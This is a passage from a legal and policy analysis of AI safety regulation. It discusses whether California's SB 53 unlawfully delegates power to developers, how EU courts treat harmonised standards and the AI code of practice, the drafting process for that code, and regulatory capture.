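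SB 53 is clearly similar. Protecting the public from catastrophic AI risk is surely a fundamental issue, yet the Act sets no standard for how much risk a developer may accept, and the developer profits from a lenient standard.

SB 53 would probably survive a similar challenge because it differs from the timber statute. The timber owners' rules had the force of law for everyone who logged in the district, and the court read the statute as displacing the county's own controls, so striking the rules down restored the county's power to protect its land. SB 53 leaves duties under other state laws in place, so striking it down would remove a protection without restoring another. A court would probably see SB 53 as requiring companies to keep their published commitments, not as giving them power to legislate.

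California also accepts privately written terms when a public body adopts them. In *Gerawan Farming, Inc. v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), as summarised by Justia, a farm company and a union could not agree on a contract, so a mediator set the terms and a state board adopted them. The California Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation. An agency that approved each developer's framework would act similarly. But the logging case suggests that the power to veto a framework might not be enough by itself, so the legislature should also give the agency a minimum standard to apply, as Braithwaite proposed.

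### Standards in EU law

European courts have treated some private rules as law. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder sued over stone that had swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. A European standards body had written the standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard formed part of EU law, so the Court could interpret it. It reasoned that EU legislation set the essential requirements, the Commission had requested and monitored the standard, and the standard had legal effects once the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

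The Court extended this reasoning to public access in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024). Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel testing, which people normally had to buy. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that affects them. It did not decide whether the standards bodies could hold copyright in the texts.

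If the EU adopts a harmonised standard for frontier models, these rulings should let the Court interpret it and help the public obtain it. They apply less clearly to the code of practice. The AI Act provides for the code and the Commission assessed it, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. Access matters less for the code because it is already public.

A developer's own framework is much further from EU law. The developer writes it without a mandate from the Commission and can change it without the Commission's consent. Someone seeking an unredacted framework held by the AI Office could not rely on the toy standards case alone, and would have to show another public interest strong enough to outweigh the company's claim to confidentiality.

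Being able to read a standard does not give the public a say in writing it. Rost objects that European standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness and human oversight into technical specifications but lack the democratic authority of the legislature that chose those ideas. The same objection would apply to a private committee that turned "acceptable risk" into a number.

### Who drafted the EU code

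Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU code, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, according to the Commission. The participants included AI developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participation was far wider than for any company framework.

The participants had unequal standing. Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite developers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society organisations, academics and others may "support the process". Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts. Rost mentions criticism that the process favoured industry access over civil society participation, but does not investigate it.

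Some extra access is reasonable, because developers have to carry out the code's measures and may describe technical problems more frankly when competitors are not listening. But the public could not hear and answer arguments made in those meetings. The most useful response to Benifei and his colleagues' complaint about late changes would have been to explain publicly who asked for each change and why the drafters accepted it. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether developers supplied better evidence or just applied more pressure.

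### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. It can't happen under a voluntary framework, because the company already controls the rules. Under the other arrangements, companies can gain influence in different ways.

Companies had their main opportunity to influence SB 53 while legislators were writing it. The state bills that passed were close to existing industry practice, and both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lost a requirement to use outside evaluators before becoming law. CSIS reports fierce opposition to that requirement in New York. This pattern is consistent with industry capture, but also with legislators doubting that evaluators were ready. Illinois kept its audit requirement, so companies do not always get such requirements removed.

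The state framework duties apply only to large frontier developers, and even a newcomer of that size could write an undemanding framework under SB 53. The fear that incumbents will use regulation to keep out new competitors, common among critics of regulatory capture, is therefore not a strong objection to these duties.

Incumbents gain more when a law treats their existing practice as sufficient, because they already have the staff and documents and can tell customers that they comply. Legislators could instead have required the combination of every company's best practices that Stelling and colleagues scored. Such a law would still have drawn on industry practice, but every developer would have had to improve.

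In the EU, companies can also influence what the code requires after it is adopted, through the code's references to best practice and through the signatories' taskforce. The AI Office can resist this influence if it has its own evidence, which is one reason its power to test models matters.

If a single agency sets a mandatory standard, a company that persuades it to relax a threshold relaxes that threshold for the whole industry. The agency would also have to recruit from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for developers or hope to. If the agency instead relied on private certifiers, they could come to depend on the same few clients.

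Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a defence against regulatory capture that could work under any statutory arrangement. They would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right to sue. If a group saw an agency excuse a missed safety test, it could bring the case itself. For AI, the group's experts would need security clearance to read results about weapons, and the government would have to fund the group well enough to compete with developers for staff. The government would also have to let other groups compete for the seat, because a single permanent representative of the public could be captured too.
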